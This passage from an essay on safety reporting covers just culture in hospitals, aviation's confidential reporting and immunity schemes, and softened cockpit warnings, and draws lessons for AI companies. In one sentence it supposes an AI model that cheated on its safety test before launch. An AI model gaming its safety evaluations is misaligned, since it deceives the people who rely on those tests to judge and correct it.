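People who sell just culture programmes are more optimistic than Edwards. The safety organization ECRI wrote an article with The Just Culture Company, a firm that sells training in the method. According to 24x7 Magazine's summary of the article, 60% of healthcare workers now think their organization responds to error without punishment, and committed organizations can improve their results by as much as 35% in one year. The 35% is a maximum, not an average. The 60% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because AHRQ has since changed the questions. The new version lets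 people answer "don't know", which in itself raises the percentage of favourable answers, according to a presentation from the Nebraska Hospital Association.

The same article ranks aviation among the most punitive of the industries it covers, and healthcare among the least. If that is right, an industry's general harshness may matter less for reporting than whether it protects people who report, as aviation does by law.

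A lenient disciplinary policy also cannot stop staff from blaming one another. For *When safety event reporting is seen as punitive* (2021), Feeser, Jackson and Savage read the safety reports filed over six months at one American university health system and judged a quarter of them punitive. These reports were more likely than the others to be about a colleague's behaviour, communication or competence. The article's full title includes a phrase used by staff, "I've been PSN-ed!", which comes from the initials of the reporting system. Where staff use reports to punish one another, someone who likes her colleagues has a good reason not to file one, whatever the hospital's policy.

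### Mersey Care's restorative programme

The best-known English programme, at Mersey Care, went further than most American ones. Mersey Care is a National Health Service trust that runs community and mental health services around Liverpool. Before the programme began, blame was common and dismissals were frequent, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2018) summary of a film about the trust. When the trust asked its staff about this, they overwhelmingly said they feared being blamed if something went wrong. One of its leaders told Northumbria University that this fear stopped people from saying what wasn't working.

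In 2016 Mersey Care introduced what it called a "Just and Learning Culture", based on restorative justice. In a conventional just culture, managers ask which rule someone broke and how culpable they were. Managers at Mersey Care were supposed to ask who had been hurt, what those people needed and who was responsible for meeting that need. The people hurt could include the member of staff who made the mistake. Accountability meant explaining what happened and helping to put it right, whereas before it might have meant suspension.

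In *Restorative Just Culture*, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues interviewed staff at Mersey Care and examined the trust's records of costs, suspensions and absence. According to *The last resort*, a later article about a similar effort in Wales, suspensions and dismissals at Mersey Care fell, staff took less time off, more of them stayed, and they reported more adverse events. Fewer suspensions should also save money, because a hospital keeps paying suspended staff while paying others to cover their shifts.

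This is what advocates of less punishment would predict, but each result has a weakness as evidence. The trust's managers decide whom to suspend, so the fall in suspensions shows only that they carried out the programme. Reports of adverse events can rise because more events occur. Most importantly, Kaur and colleagues compared Mersey Care with its own past and not with similar trusts over the same years. If a trust starts with unusually many suspensions, the number is likely to fall over the next few years anyway, and other changes at the trust or in the health service could have affected absence and reporting.

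The study was also not independent. Two of its five authors worked for Mersey Care, and the other three were affiliated with a consultancy called Art of Work. One of these three was Sidney Dekker, the academic whose ideas the programme put into practice. Mersey Care later worked with Northumbria University to create a course that teaches the method to other organizations. An independent study with a comparison group would provide much stronger evidence, though these interests don't make the findings false.

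*Restorative Just Culture* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker, 2024) cites one review that found little empirical evidence on the benefits of just culture in healthcare, and another author who concluded that many of the changes were more symbolic than real. It also mentions a restorative effort that did not last, partly because the organization around it remained punitive. It cites some favourable studies too, including one in which a restorative approach increased safety and satisfaction with how incidents were handled.

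The researchers themselves compared seven cases, mostly from the Dutch armed forces. They had been involved in these cases, so the comparison is more a source of ideas than a test. It seemed to help when leaders were "tough on content, soft on relationships", which is close to the difference between a gentle culture and niceness. At one European airline, crews and managers use recorded data to replay puzzling flights together. They agree beforehand that nobody will open a disciplinary investigation into a flight once its crew has asked for a replay.

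Another case shows that people can report a great deal without much benefit. A group of air traffic controllers had a voice system that kept failing, so at times they could not talk to the aircraft. They reported every fault and asked for flights to stop, but managers only reduced the traffic. Nobody punished the controllers for speaking up, but they felt that nobody had listened, and their resentment lasted even after engineers had fixed the system.

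Some governments have promoted restorative responses without waiting for better evidence. *Restorative initiatives*, a 2025 overview of five countries, notes that under New Zealand's national policy on adverse events, health services have been expected to offer a restorative response since 2023. Such responses are still not widespread in California.

### A randomized trial of feedback

Most of these problems come from comparing hospitals that chose to change either with hospitals that did not or with their own past. A randomized trial avoids this because chance decides who gets the programme. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles have run what they believe is the first such trial for hospital incident reporting. *Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. The researchers sorted 20 nursing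 units, with about 1,980 nurses, into groups of four similar units, then randomly assigned two units in each group to the new programme. The other two kept the hospital's usual reporting system.

The programme does little about punishment directly. Instead it tries to make reporting worth the trouble:

1. The nurses and managers of a unit choose one kind of drug error that worries them, the *target event*.
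2. The nurses learn to write reports that describe the causes of an error, such as a confusing label or a noisy room.
3. For a limited period, researchers remind them to report the target event, near misses included.
4. A colleague assigned to the project interviews staff and looks for solutions that have worked elsewhere.
5. The unit's leaders decide what to change, and the nurses hear what the investigation found and what will be done.

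The trial is also designed to measure errors separately from reports. Nurses and doctors use trigger tools to look for drug errors in the records of 1,520 hospital stays, without knowing which units had the programme. If reports go up while the errors in the records stay level or fall, the programme has made people more willing to report. Edmondson could not make this check with her eight units.

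The trial was due to finish in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published. Berdahl and colleagues named two main outcomes, the rate of reports about the target event and the number of causes that each report describes. The public registry entry from Cedars-Sinai (2022) lists the reporting rate as a secondary outcome, and its main outcomes are the number of causes, nurses' attitudes and the rate of drug errors. With so many measures, one or two could easily look good by chance, so it will matter which results the researchers emphasize.

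For now, only pilot studies are available. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes them. In the first, on two units in early 2019, reports rose from an average of four a week to ten, and the share about near misses rose from 6% to 47%. The nurses' ratings of safety culture, which included whether mistakes were held against them, rose by only three or four percentage points. It seems that people can report much more without feeling much safer, at least over seven weeks in which they are being asked to report.

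The second pilot had nearly the opposite result. A stroke unit chose to focus on errors involving its automated drug cabinet, a locked machine that releases medicines to nurses. In the six months before the pilot, the nurses filed 48 reports about drugs, including 18 about the cabinet. During the six-month pilot, they filed 41, including 8 about the cabinet. The unit also grew from 26 to 59 full-time nurses during the project, which should have increased the number of reports.

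But the nurses described many problems when asked. The investigators identified 21 causes of the problem, of which 17 came up only in interviews and one came only from a written report. The most common complaint was that people interrupted nurses while they were taking drugs from the cabinet, which stood in an open area by the nurses' station. This happened so often that the nurses had stopped seeing it as something to report. The unit's leaders put up a "quiet zone" sign and had staff put off non-urgent phone calls during the morning drug round.

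Seferian and colleagues suspect that many nurses were more comfortable telling a neutral outsider than writing a report their supervisors would read. They also think the frequent visits gave nurses another way to raise problems, so fewer of them filled in the form. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case the number of reports fell while the hospital learned more. An AI company that judged its culture only by the number of forms its staff submitted could mistake a similar drop for a worsening culture, especially if engineers prefer to take their worries to someone outside their own team.

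Seferian and colleagues published the pilots in the *Journal of Patient Safety* in March 2026. The pilots were too small for statistical tests and took place at a well-funded hospital, on units with enthusiastic managers. Even if the full trial succeeds, it will not show which part of the programme made the difference. It also provides little evidence about what would happen in a hospital where nurses have good reason to fear for their jobs.

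### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

Taking the wrong drug from a cabinet, the error that the stroke unit wanted to prevent, led to a death and a criminal conviction in Tennessee. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to give Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, the sedative Versed before a scan. When Vaught could not find it in the cabinet, she used an override to reach more drugs and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died the next day.

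Vaught admitted her mistake as soon as it came to light. The hospital dismissed her. The state's health department at first took no action against her licence, but the nursing board revoked it in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

People who accept the principles of just culture can still disagree about this case. Prosecutors stressed that Vaught had overlooked several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Her defenders replied that nurses at the hospital routinely used the override because of problems with its computer system, so her using it was not evidence of carelessness. In Marx's terms, using the override might be a shortcut that everyone took, and misreading the vial might be a human error. But a person can be criminally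 negligent for failing to notice a risk they should have noticed, so a court can convict someone whom a just culture would not discipline.

Nursing organizations, including the American Nurses Association, warned that the Vaught verdict would make nurses less willing to admit mistakes. The argument is a good one, because a hospital's promise of leniency does not bind prosecutors. A nurse who has read about the case may still wonder who else will see her report, even if her manager is kind.

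These warnings were predictions, and they are hard to test. Nurses who are asked whether they would now hesitate to report an error may express anger at the verdict as much as a change in their behaviour. Comparing the number of reports before and after March 2022 would not settle the question either, because the pandemic and staff shortages affected both the number of errors and the time nurses had for paperwork. A convincing study would use chart review to compare the share of errors that staff reported in each period. Any effect would probably be largest for near misses, which are the easiest to keep quiet about.

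### Repeated neglect of known rules

Vaught's defenders worry about too much punishment, while other critics think hospitals became too lenient. *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, which looked back at an influential 1999 report on medical error, recorded an early form of this second objection, that blaming systems instead of individuals would make doctors less accountable for their performance.

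In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors prominent in the patient safety movement, accepted that most errors are honest mistakes and that hospitals should respond by improving their systems. But they thought "no blame" had become an excuse for clinicians who repeatedly ignored rules they knew and could easily follow. Their main example was hand hygiene. Many hospitals had trained their doctors and put dispensers by every door, yet a large share of doctors still did not clean their hands. Wachter and Pronovost proposed modest penalties for people who persisted, such as a week without seeing patients. The hospital would first have to show that the rule mattered, that staff knew about it and that there was a fair way to check who followed it.

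The usual reply is that just culture never meant an absence of blame. ECRI and The Just Culture Company tell leaders to be "fiercely intolerant of highly culpable behavior" and not to overlook a bad choice merely because nobody was hurt. This is a good answer to the charge that just culture protects reckless people, but it is less convincing about hand hygiene. The same list tells leaders to stop disciplining staff for at-risk behaviour, and a standard example of that is a doctor who doesn't wash their hands because nobody else does.

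Marx's scheme can accommodate the objection if managers keep track of their coaching. The first time a doctor doesn't wash his hands, he may not have thought about the danger. After a manager has explained it to him three times, another lapse looks more like a conscious choice. The disagreement is then mostly about how many warnings someone should get. But many managers find it unpleasant to warn a well-liked colleague and write it down, and in a workplace that values niceness they may never do it, so each lapse would be treated as the doctor's first.

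Penalties of this kind need not discourage reporting. Wachter and Pronovost wanted hospitals to check compliance themselves, for instance by watching who washes their hands, so that punishment would not depend on anyone's confession. An AI company could similarly use its access logs to discipline an engineer who repeatedly approved test results without opening them, and still promise leniency to anyone who reported a mistake. This would be much harder where only a colleague has seen the neglect. A nurse who knows that her report could get a friend suspended for a week may speak to him privately instead, or say nothing.

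## Immunity and confidential reporting in aviation

A nurse who keeps quiet because her report could get a friend suspended might speak up if the report protected the friend too. American aviation tried this kind of protection in 1968, and regulators have since offered, withdrawn, narrowed and extended protection for people who report. Aviation therefore has some of the most direct evidence on how the threat of punishment affects reporting. The figures are patchy, but people seem to have reported more when they trusted the protection.

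### The near-miss study of 1968

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had encouraged pilots since 1959 to report near mid-air collisions, but believed that many still did not. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the circular that announced a new scheme, gave fear of enforcement action as the likely reason. Even the people who did report often left out useful details. The FAA therefore promised that if anyone reported a near miss that happened in 1968, it would take no action against anyone involved, even if it found that they had broken the rules. One pilot's report would also protect the other pilot and the air traffic controller.

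Besides the change in immunity, the FAA told controllers to stop asking pilots who were vague about a close call whether they intended to file an "official" report. This could have raised or lowered the number of reports.

According to an FAA chronology copied by aiREFORM, the study found that most of the hazardous near misses happened in congested airspace near large airports, where aircraft directed by controllers mixed with others whose pilots were flying by sight.

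It is less clear what happened when the immunity ended. Eisenbraun wrote in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that the FAA revoked it after about a year, that the number of reports "fell dramatically", and that the FAA then gave up because there were too few to be useful. He had the date wrong, as the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) shows that the immunity lasted until the end of 1971. He gave no figures for the fall. His source was testimony to Congress in 1979, when aviation groups were defending the immunity in a later scheme.

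Finlayson and Ims (1983), who studied aviation's experience for the US nuclear regulator, gave a different account in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*. They wrote that pilots had been apathetic about the 1960s scheme from the start because they did not trust the promise of immunity. Both accounts could be partly right if pilots filed a modest number of reports at first and far fewer later. Without annual counts, though, the episode is weak evidence about how much immunity matters.

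When the FAA withdrew the immunity, its 1972 circular encouraged people to keep reporting and told them to expect corrective action "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature". If Eisenbraun was right about the fall, reports dropped sharply even though the regulator had promised to respond gently.

### From no reports to thousands

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, misinterpreted an ambiguous approach procedure and flew into a mountainside in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had a safety reporting programme, so it warned its own pilots and told the FAA. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, Linda Connell of NASA said that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".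 Nobody passed the United crew's warning on to other airlines, so more candour from pilots would not have prevented the crash.

In 1975 the FAA set up a reporting programme that offered limited immunity and anonymity. AOPA reports that the programme received no reports in its first six months. Pilots did not want to describe possible violations to the agency that punished violations. Some also had bad memories of the FAA's earlier work on near misses. Eisenbraun wrote that people who had contributed to that work believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data.

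The FAA then asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to discipline pilots, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year but received more than 5,000. Eisenbraun described the increase as roughly tenfold, which is inconsistent with a starting point of zero, but the increase was very large on either account.

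This comparison is more informative than the one from 1968 because the FAA had already offered immunity in 1975. The main difference was who would read the reports. Another difference was that the organizations representing pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the new system to their members. In return, the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. Still, the lack of reports in 1975 is good evidence that a promise of immunity achieves little if people distrust whoever makes it. An AI company could have the same problem if safety reports go to the managers who decide on promotions.

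### What happens to a report

Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how the system worked in the mid-1990s, when he was its director. Finlayson and Ims described much the same process a decade earlier. People can now file online, but the principle has not changed.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other witness fills in a form. The person's name and contact details go on a strip that NASA can detach.
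2. A lawyer who knows aviation reads the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with the name attached. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. NASA does not search reports for breaches of aviation rules, and it does not tell the FAA about any that it notices.
3. An analyst, often a retired pilot or controller, studies the report and may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail. In 1979 about 16% of reports called for this, and the analysts managed to reach about 70% of those reporters.
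4. The analyst removes the names of people, companies and aircraft. NASA stamps the strip with a date and mails it back to the reporter, who can use it as proof of having filed.
5. The analyst records what contributed to the event and what stopped it from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks the work before it goes into the database.
6. NASA alerts whoever might be able to fix an urgent hazard, and publishes more general lessons in a monthly bulletin.

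Eisenbraun gives an example of how this can help. On a moonless night, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet and then directed him by radar. The pilot began to worry about the mountains and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before someone told him it was 4,800 feet. He reported this to NASA. His report alone might have looked like one pilot's misunderstanding, but NASA had already received a similar one from another pilot. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

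Reporters also hear back within days. In Reynard's time they received a letter of thanks, the latest bulletin, two blank forms and, where possible, a short personal note from the analyst. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results, which fits what hospital staff said about feedback.

The system protects reporters in two ways, which Reynard distinguished with legal terms. *Use immunity* means that the FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to discipline anybody. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* cites the regulation that forbids this, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. *Transactional immunity* applies when the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, for instance because a controller saw it on radar. The FAA may then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions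 hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days. According to slides from NASA (2021), the 10 days can also run from when the person learned of the violation or should have.

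A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can avoid a penalty by reporting it promptly, but one who goes there deliberately cannot. Reynard thought that a reporting system might conceivably succeed without this immunity, but not without confidentiality. NASA seems to have kept reports confidential. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, it has never revealed a reporter's identity in more than 1.4 million reports.

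### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original waiver was much broader. If anyone filed a report in time, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved, as it had in 1968. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He objected that people could escape punishment even for an offence "committed in full public view". He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond did not think it would matter much if the reporting system collapsed, because the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports identified.

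John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency had caused much of the trouble itself. In about 28% of the halted cases, it had not asked NASA within the required 45 days whether a report existed. NASA's managers looked at about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of those cases the waiver did not apply, but FAA staff apparently had not realised this.

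The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from how many people reported somebody else's mistake. According to Bond, observers or other third parties had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. He took this as a sign that the system could survive without immunity, presumably because those people didn't need it themselves. But they may have been willing to report only because the waiver covered the people whose mistakes they described. John Leyden, the president of the controllers' union, said that controllers would be very reluctant to report candidly if doing so could implicate their colleagues. His fear was partly mistaken, since Bond's plan would still have kept the names in reports from the FAA. But people decide whether to report based on what they believe about the rules, and many in aviation did not believe the FAA.

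The compromise, which took effect in July 1979, kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report, and only if that person had a clean record. The FAA later relaxed this condition to require a clean record for only the previous five years.

The published totals suggest that reporting fell by roughly a quarter after the dispute. The system received about 16,000 reports in its first three years, or some 5,500 a year. By January 1983 the total had passed 32,000, which implies about 4,200 a year after the dispute. Controllers had sent nearly half of the early reports. Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety* that they went on strike in 1981 and three-quarters of them lost their jobs. Losing so many potential reporters could easily explain the whole decline, so the narrower waiver probably did little to reduce the total, although it may have made people less willing to report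 their colleagues.

### Why the count has grown

The number of reports later rose under the narrower waiver, to about 32,000 a year by 1997 (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1997) and about 45,000 in 2007 (NASA, 2008). The system itself forecast more than 108,000 for 2019 (General Aviation News, *More than 108,000 ASRS reports will be filed in 2019*, 2019). NASA marked the system's fiftieth anniversary in April 2026 with *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

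The growth in reports since 1997 does not mean that flying has become more than three times as dangerous. NASA warns users of the database that they cannot infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it, since the reports are voluntary and unverified. The FAA also cautions that many events go unreported and that some people file to reduce their own culpability.

The growth in reports comes partly from a change in how they reach NASA, so it does not show that pilots have become three times as candid. In 2008 online forms made up about half of the reports that people sent to NASA directly but only a fifth of all the reports it received, so direct reports must have been about two-fifths of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from airlines and other organizations that run their own programmes and forward the reports. The total would rise as more of these organizations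 joined, even if no pilot became more willing to report.

The waiver also gives people a selfish reason to file, which Dyer calls the "carrot" in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*. Since 1979 the waiver has protected only the person who files, so if two pilots make a mistake together, each has a reason to send a report. Eisenbraun predicted that this would keep the number of reports up while changing what that number meant. Programmes outside NASA also receive several reports about the same event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. Both totals were lower than the year before. The foundation regards this as an encouraging sign of better safety, but it plans to check whether its members are just tired of reporting.

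A report filed out of self-interest can still be useful, because a pilot who wants to keep his licence has to describe what happened. Reynard found that people admitted to human errors in more than 70% of reports. But self-interest cannot explain every report. According to one estimate that Eisenbraun cites, only about 3% of reports in the late 1970s concerned matters that the FAA might have punished. Some of the other reporters may have filed as insurance because they were unsure whether they had broken a rule, but many seem to have reported hazards for which they faced no penalty.

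Counts can even change because of what happens in the office that receives the reports. After the controllers' strike, the FAA often pointed to a falling number of near-miss reports as a sign that the skies were still safe. (These were reports to the FAA itself, not to NASA.) A consumer group was suspicious and obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions. It discovered that many had never entered the national database, because the FAA logged only those that its inspectors had investigated, and some had never reached headquarters. Moore gives the corrected figures:

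| Year | Near misses first announced | Near misses after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 |

Near misses had in fact been rising since the strike. Pilots had reported them, but the FAA had lost track of the reports. An AI company could mislead itself in the same way if it counts only the incidents its safety team has finished investigating, particularly if the team falls behind in a busy year.

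More reports are not always more useful, either. According to an FAA notice, the Civil Aeronautics Board, another US regulator, wanted to end an older voluntary scheme for reporting near misses because the data had become predictable after three years. The board thought further statistics would be "merely repetitious".

### Denmark, American Airlines and the European Union

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers did not report their mistakes. The following year parliament passed a law that made reporting confidential and protected people from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. By the usual account, Danish air traffic control had been receiving about 15 reports a year and received more than 900 in the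 first year under the new law.

The number of incidents cannot have risen sixtyfold in a year, so Danish controllers must have become far more willing to report them. The law reduced their risk of being punished for reporting, but it also made reporting compulsory and allowed the authorities to punish people who failed to report. Both changes may have encouraged reporting, so the Danish case does not show that removing punishment works by itself.

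Protection that depends on an agreement can easily disappear, as it did at American Airlines. Many US airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program, which the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA run by agreement. Representatives of all three review each report and decide how to respond. Such a programme can protect pilots from their employer, whereas the FAA's waiver covers only penalties from the FAA. American's programme dated from the 1990s but lapsed in late 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on when the company could discipline pilots who reported. It later resumed. A friendlier tone would not have resolved the dispute unless one side had also given way on the terms of protection.

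The European Union has put much of this protection into law. Regulation 376/2014 defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for acts, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The definition does not mention warmth or courtesy. It is close to Reason's substitution test, which also takes training and experience into account.

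The regulation also requires staff to report certain serious events within 72 hours. It generally prevents employers from using a report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. An air traffic controller in Europe can therefore report a friend's honest mistake with some confidence that their employer will not punish the friend, much as American pilots could before 1979. But the regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so it could not entirely reassure someone who feared a prosecution like RaDonda Vaught's.

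### Rules compared with kindness

None of these schemes depended on people being gentle with each other, and trust in a rule can apparently make up for a good deal of ill will. Relations between the FAA and the people it regulated were openly hostile in the 1970s. Yet thousands of people a year reported their own mistakes to NASA, because they trusted it to remove their names and trusted the FAA's waiver.

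Kindness may still help. Aviation's schemes mostly don't depend on how colleagues treat each other, because the report goes to a stranger and the colleague may never find out about it. Nobody seems to have compared reporting to NASA by friendly and unfriendly crews. NASA's staff are also polite to the people who write to them, and the thank-you letters may well help. But the FAA's experience in 1972 suggests that politeness doesn't make up for a lack of protection, and its experience in 1975 suggests that even protected reporters need to trust the scheme.

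Confidential reporting also has limits. NASA (2017) describes its system as one for learning, not for whistleblowing or holding people to account, so it would be little use to someone who believes that a manager is knowingly hiding a danger and wants that manager stopped. It is also too slow for urgent problems. A co-pilot who notices that the plane is too low has to tell the captain immediately, and whether the captain understands depends on how the co-pilot phrases it. An engineer who discovers the day before a launch that a model cheated on its safety test is in a similar position.

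Finlayson and Ims recommended that nuclear power adopt the main features of aviation's reporting model, and *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes how US veterans' hospitals did so. The model would be harder to copy at an AI company. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands by deleting a few names, but if only four people worked on a test, any useful description of what went wrong may reveal who wrote it. Removing enough detail to protect the reporter could make the report useless for fixing the problem. An outside body that pooled reports from several companies could hide people better, though it would probably still need details of the AI model to understand what happened. For a small team, it may be more realistic to assume that colleagues will guess who reported, and to forbid retaliation, than to promise anonymity.

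## Polite warnings in airline cockpits

Safety investigators have worried since at least the 1970s that first officers, who rank below captains, word urgent warnings too softly. The usual example is Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed in January 1982, although politeness explains less of that crash than people often assume.

### Air Florida Flight 90

Snow at Washington National Airport delayed the flight by about an hour and three-quarters. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982), ground staff finished deicing the Boeing 737 at 3:10 p.m., but the plane then spent nearly 50 minutes in falling snow before takeoff. While they waited, the two pilots talked about the ice on the wings. The captain mentioned going to the hangar to get deiced and the first officer agreed, but neither pursued it.

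The pilots had also left the engines' anti-ice system off. Ice blocked the probes that measure pressure at the engine inlets, so the gauges showed the planned takeoff setting of 2.04 when the true figure was about 1.70. The first officer was flying the aircraft, but only the captain could decide to abandon the takeoff.

As the engines powered up, the first officer saw a reading that looked wrong and asked whether it seemed right. A few seconds later he said it was not right. The captain answered that it was, and called out their speed, 80 knots. The first officer disagreed again and got no reply. About nine seconds later he added "maybe it is", and after the captain called 120 knots, "I don't know". The aircraft took off, began to stall and hit a bridge over the Potomac River about a minute after the first officer's question. The crash killed 78 people, including four in vehicles on the bridge.

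Investigators calculated that the captain could have stopped safely on the runway at any speed up to 120 knots, which gave him a little over 20 seconds from the first remark. The NTSB named his failure to stop as part of the probable cause, along with the unused anti-ice system and the decision to take off with snow or ice on the wings. It found that the first officer had clearly expressed his doubts, but that his comments were "not assertive". Both descriptions are fair, because he was fairly blunt about the instruments but never told the captain to stop.

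There is little sign that the copilot held back to spare the captain's feelings. People who knew him thought he would readily speak up if he knew something specific was wrong, but here he probably didn't. The gauges for both engines gave matching readings, and the slow acceleration would have been hard to notice at first. He had made only two takeoffs or landings in icy conditions for the airline, and the captain had made eight since his promotion. When a superior flatly contradicts someone who is already unsure, "maybe it is" could be deference or honest doubt, and nobody could ask him which it was because both men died.

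### What happens to softened remarks

The linguist Charlotte Linde and her colleagues tested more systematically whether soft wording causes warnings to fail. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, analysed cockpit transcripts from eight crashes, including Flight 90. They divided the transcripts into 1,725 utterances and scored how mitigated, or softened, each one was. They illustrated the four levels with a request to close a window:

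- *Aggravated:* "Listen, close that damn window right now."
- *Direct:* "Close the window."
- *Low mitigation:* "Would you close the window?"
- *High mitigation:* "Please, would you mind closing the window?"

To check that the scale did not just reflect their own judgment, the researchers had six airline crew members score 31 utterances. The crew members agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, which just met the usual standard.

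The researchers then looked at new topics that nobody else took up and suggestions to the captain that he did not approve. Both kinds of failed remark were more softened on average than their successful counterparts. The differences were statistically significant, with 266 utterances in the first comparison and 62 in the second. But the researchers reported only significance tests, not how often soft and direct remarks failed, so it is hard to tell how much the wording mattered.

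They also found that crew members softened requests to superiors more than requests to subordinates, and that everyone spoke more directly once the crew recognised an emergency. In 1988 Linde published a further analysis that added transcripts from fourteen simulator sessions, and again found that softened topics and suggestions were more likely to fail.

This does not prove that the softening caused the failures. Pilots may soften a remark because they are unsure of it or think it unimportant, and a captain may be right to ignore many such remarks. The researchers also chose the eight crash transcripts from cases in which the crew's coordination had broken down. Many softened remarks may work well on flights that land safely.

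Another difficulty is that a warning can get a reply and still achieve nothing, as happened on Flight 90. Because the captain replied to the first officer's doubts, the topic would probably count as a success. An engineer's concern would succeed in the same limited sense if her manager thanked her for raising it and then launched anyway.

### How pilots correct each other

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, avoided part of this problem by giving every pilot the same mistakes to correct. They asked 157 pilots from three American airlines to read eight short incidents and write down exactly what they would say. Captains read about errors by a first officer, and first officers read about the same errors by a captain. In one incident the other pilot was heading for a storm that showed on the weather radar. The researchers sorted the requests into six types:

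| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted. When the danger was greater, commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests, and crew obligation statements rose from 4% to 16% of first officers' requests. First officers still hinted more than anything else. The remarks on Flight 90 were hints because they pointed to a problem and left the captain to work out what to do.

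Fischer and Orasanu had expected pilots to be more indirect about embarrassing mistakes, to protect each other's pride. Captains did use more hints for such mistakes, but they also used more commands. First officers were more direct about them when the risk was low and less direct when it was high. The first officers' indirectness at high risk is worrying, because that is when it could do the most damage. But this result did not recur clearly among 376 European pilots. In two of the three European groups, embarrassment made no significant difference to what first officers wrote. In the third, first officers used more hints and more commands for embarrassing mistakes.

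The effect of rank was more consistent. Female captains also preferred commands and female first officers preferred hints. The gap between ranks was narrower in Europe, which surprised the researchers because earlier surveys had found European crews more hierarchical. Survey answers about hierarchy may be a poor guide to how people speak to their boss.

In a final study, 63 pilots rated how well each phrasing would work on them. Captains and first officers both favoured crew obligation statements over commands, even when the danger was high. They rated requests that included a reason as more effective and no less direct. Captains also thought that hints from a first officer would work better than commands.

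This contradicts the evidence from the crashes less than it seems to, because Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem and also kept a positive atmosphere in the crew, so the ratings partly measured courtesy. The captains had also just read a description of the problem, so they could hardly miss what a hint referred to, whereas a captain on a snowy runway with another aircraft landing behind him might well miss it. The crew obligation statement, which the pilots liked best, is polite but still specifies what to do, so a warning can be clear without being rude.

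### Is niceness to blame?

None of these studies measured how kindly crews treated each other. Rank seems to matter more than niceness, since captains mostly gave orders. If gentle manners were the main reason for soft warnings, captains should have softened theirs too. Even so, a first officer might hint because he fears the captain, trusts the captain's judgement over his own, or feels that a correction would humiliate the captain.

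These explanations make different predictions, including about what a gentle culture would do:

| Reason for softening | When people should soften less | Likely effect of a gentle culture |
|---|---|---|
| Rank itself | They are speaking to an equal or a junior | Less softening, if superiors invite correction |
| Fear of punishment | The listener has no power over their career | Less softening |
| Uncertainty | A second instrument confirms the problem | Slightly less, since people can check their doubts without embarrassment |
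| Niceness | The mistake is not embarrassing, or the listener is a stranger | More softening |

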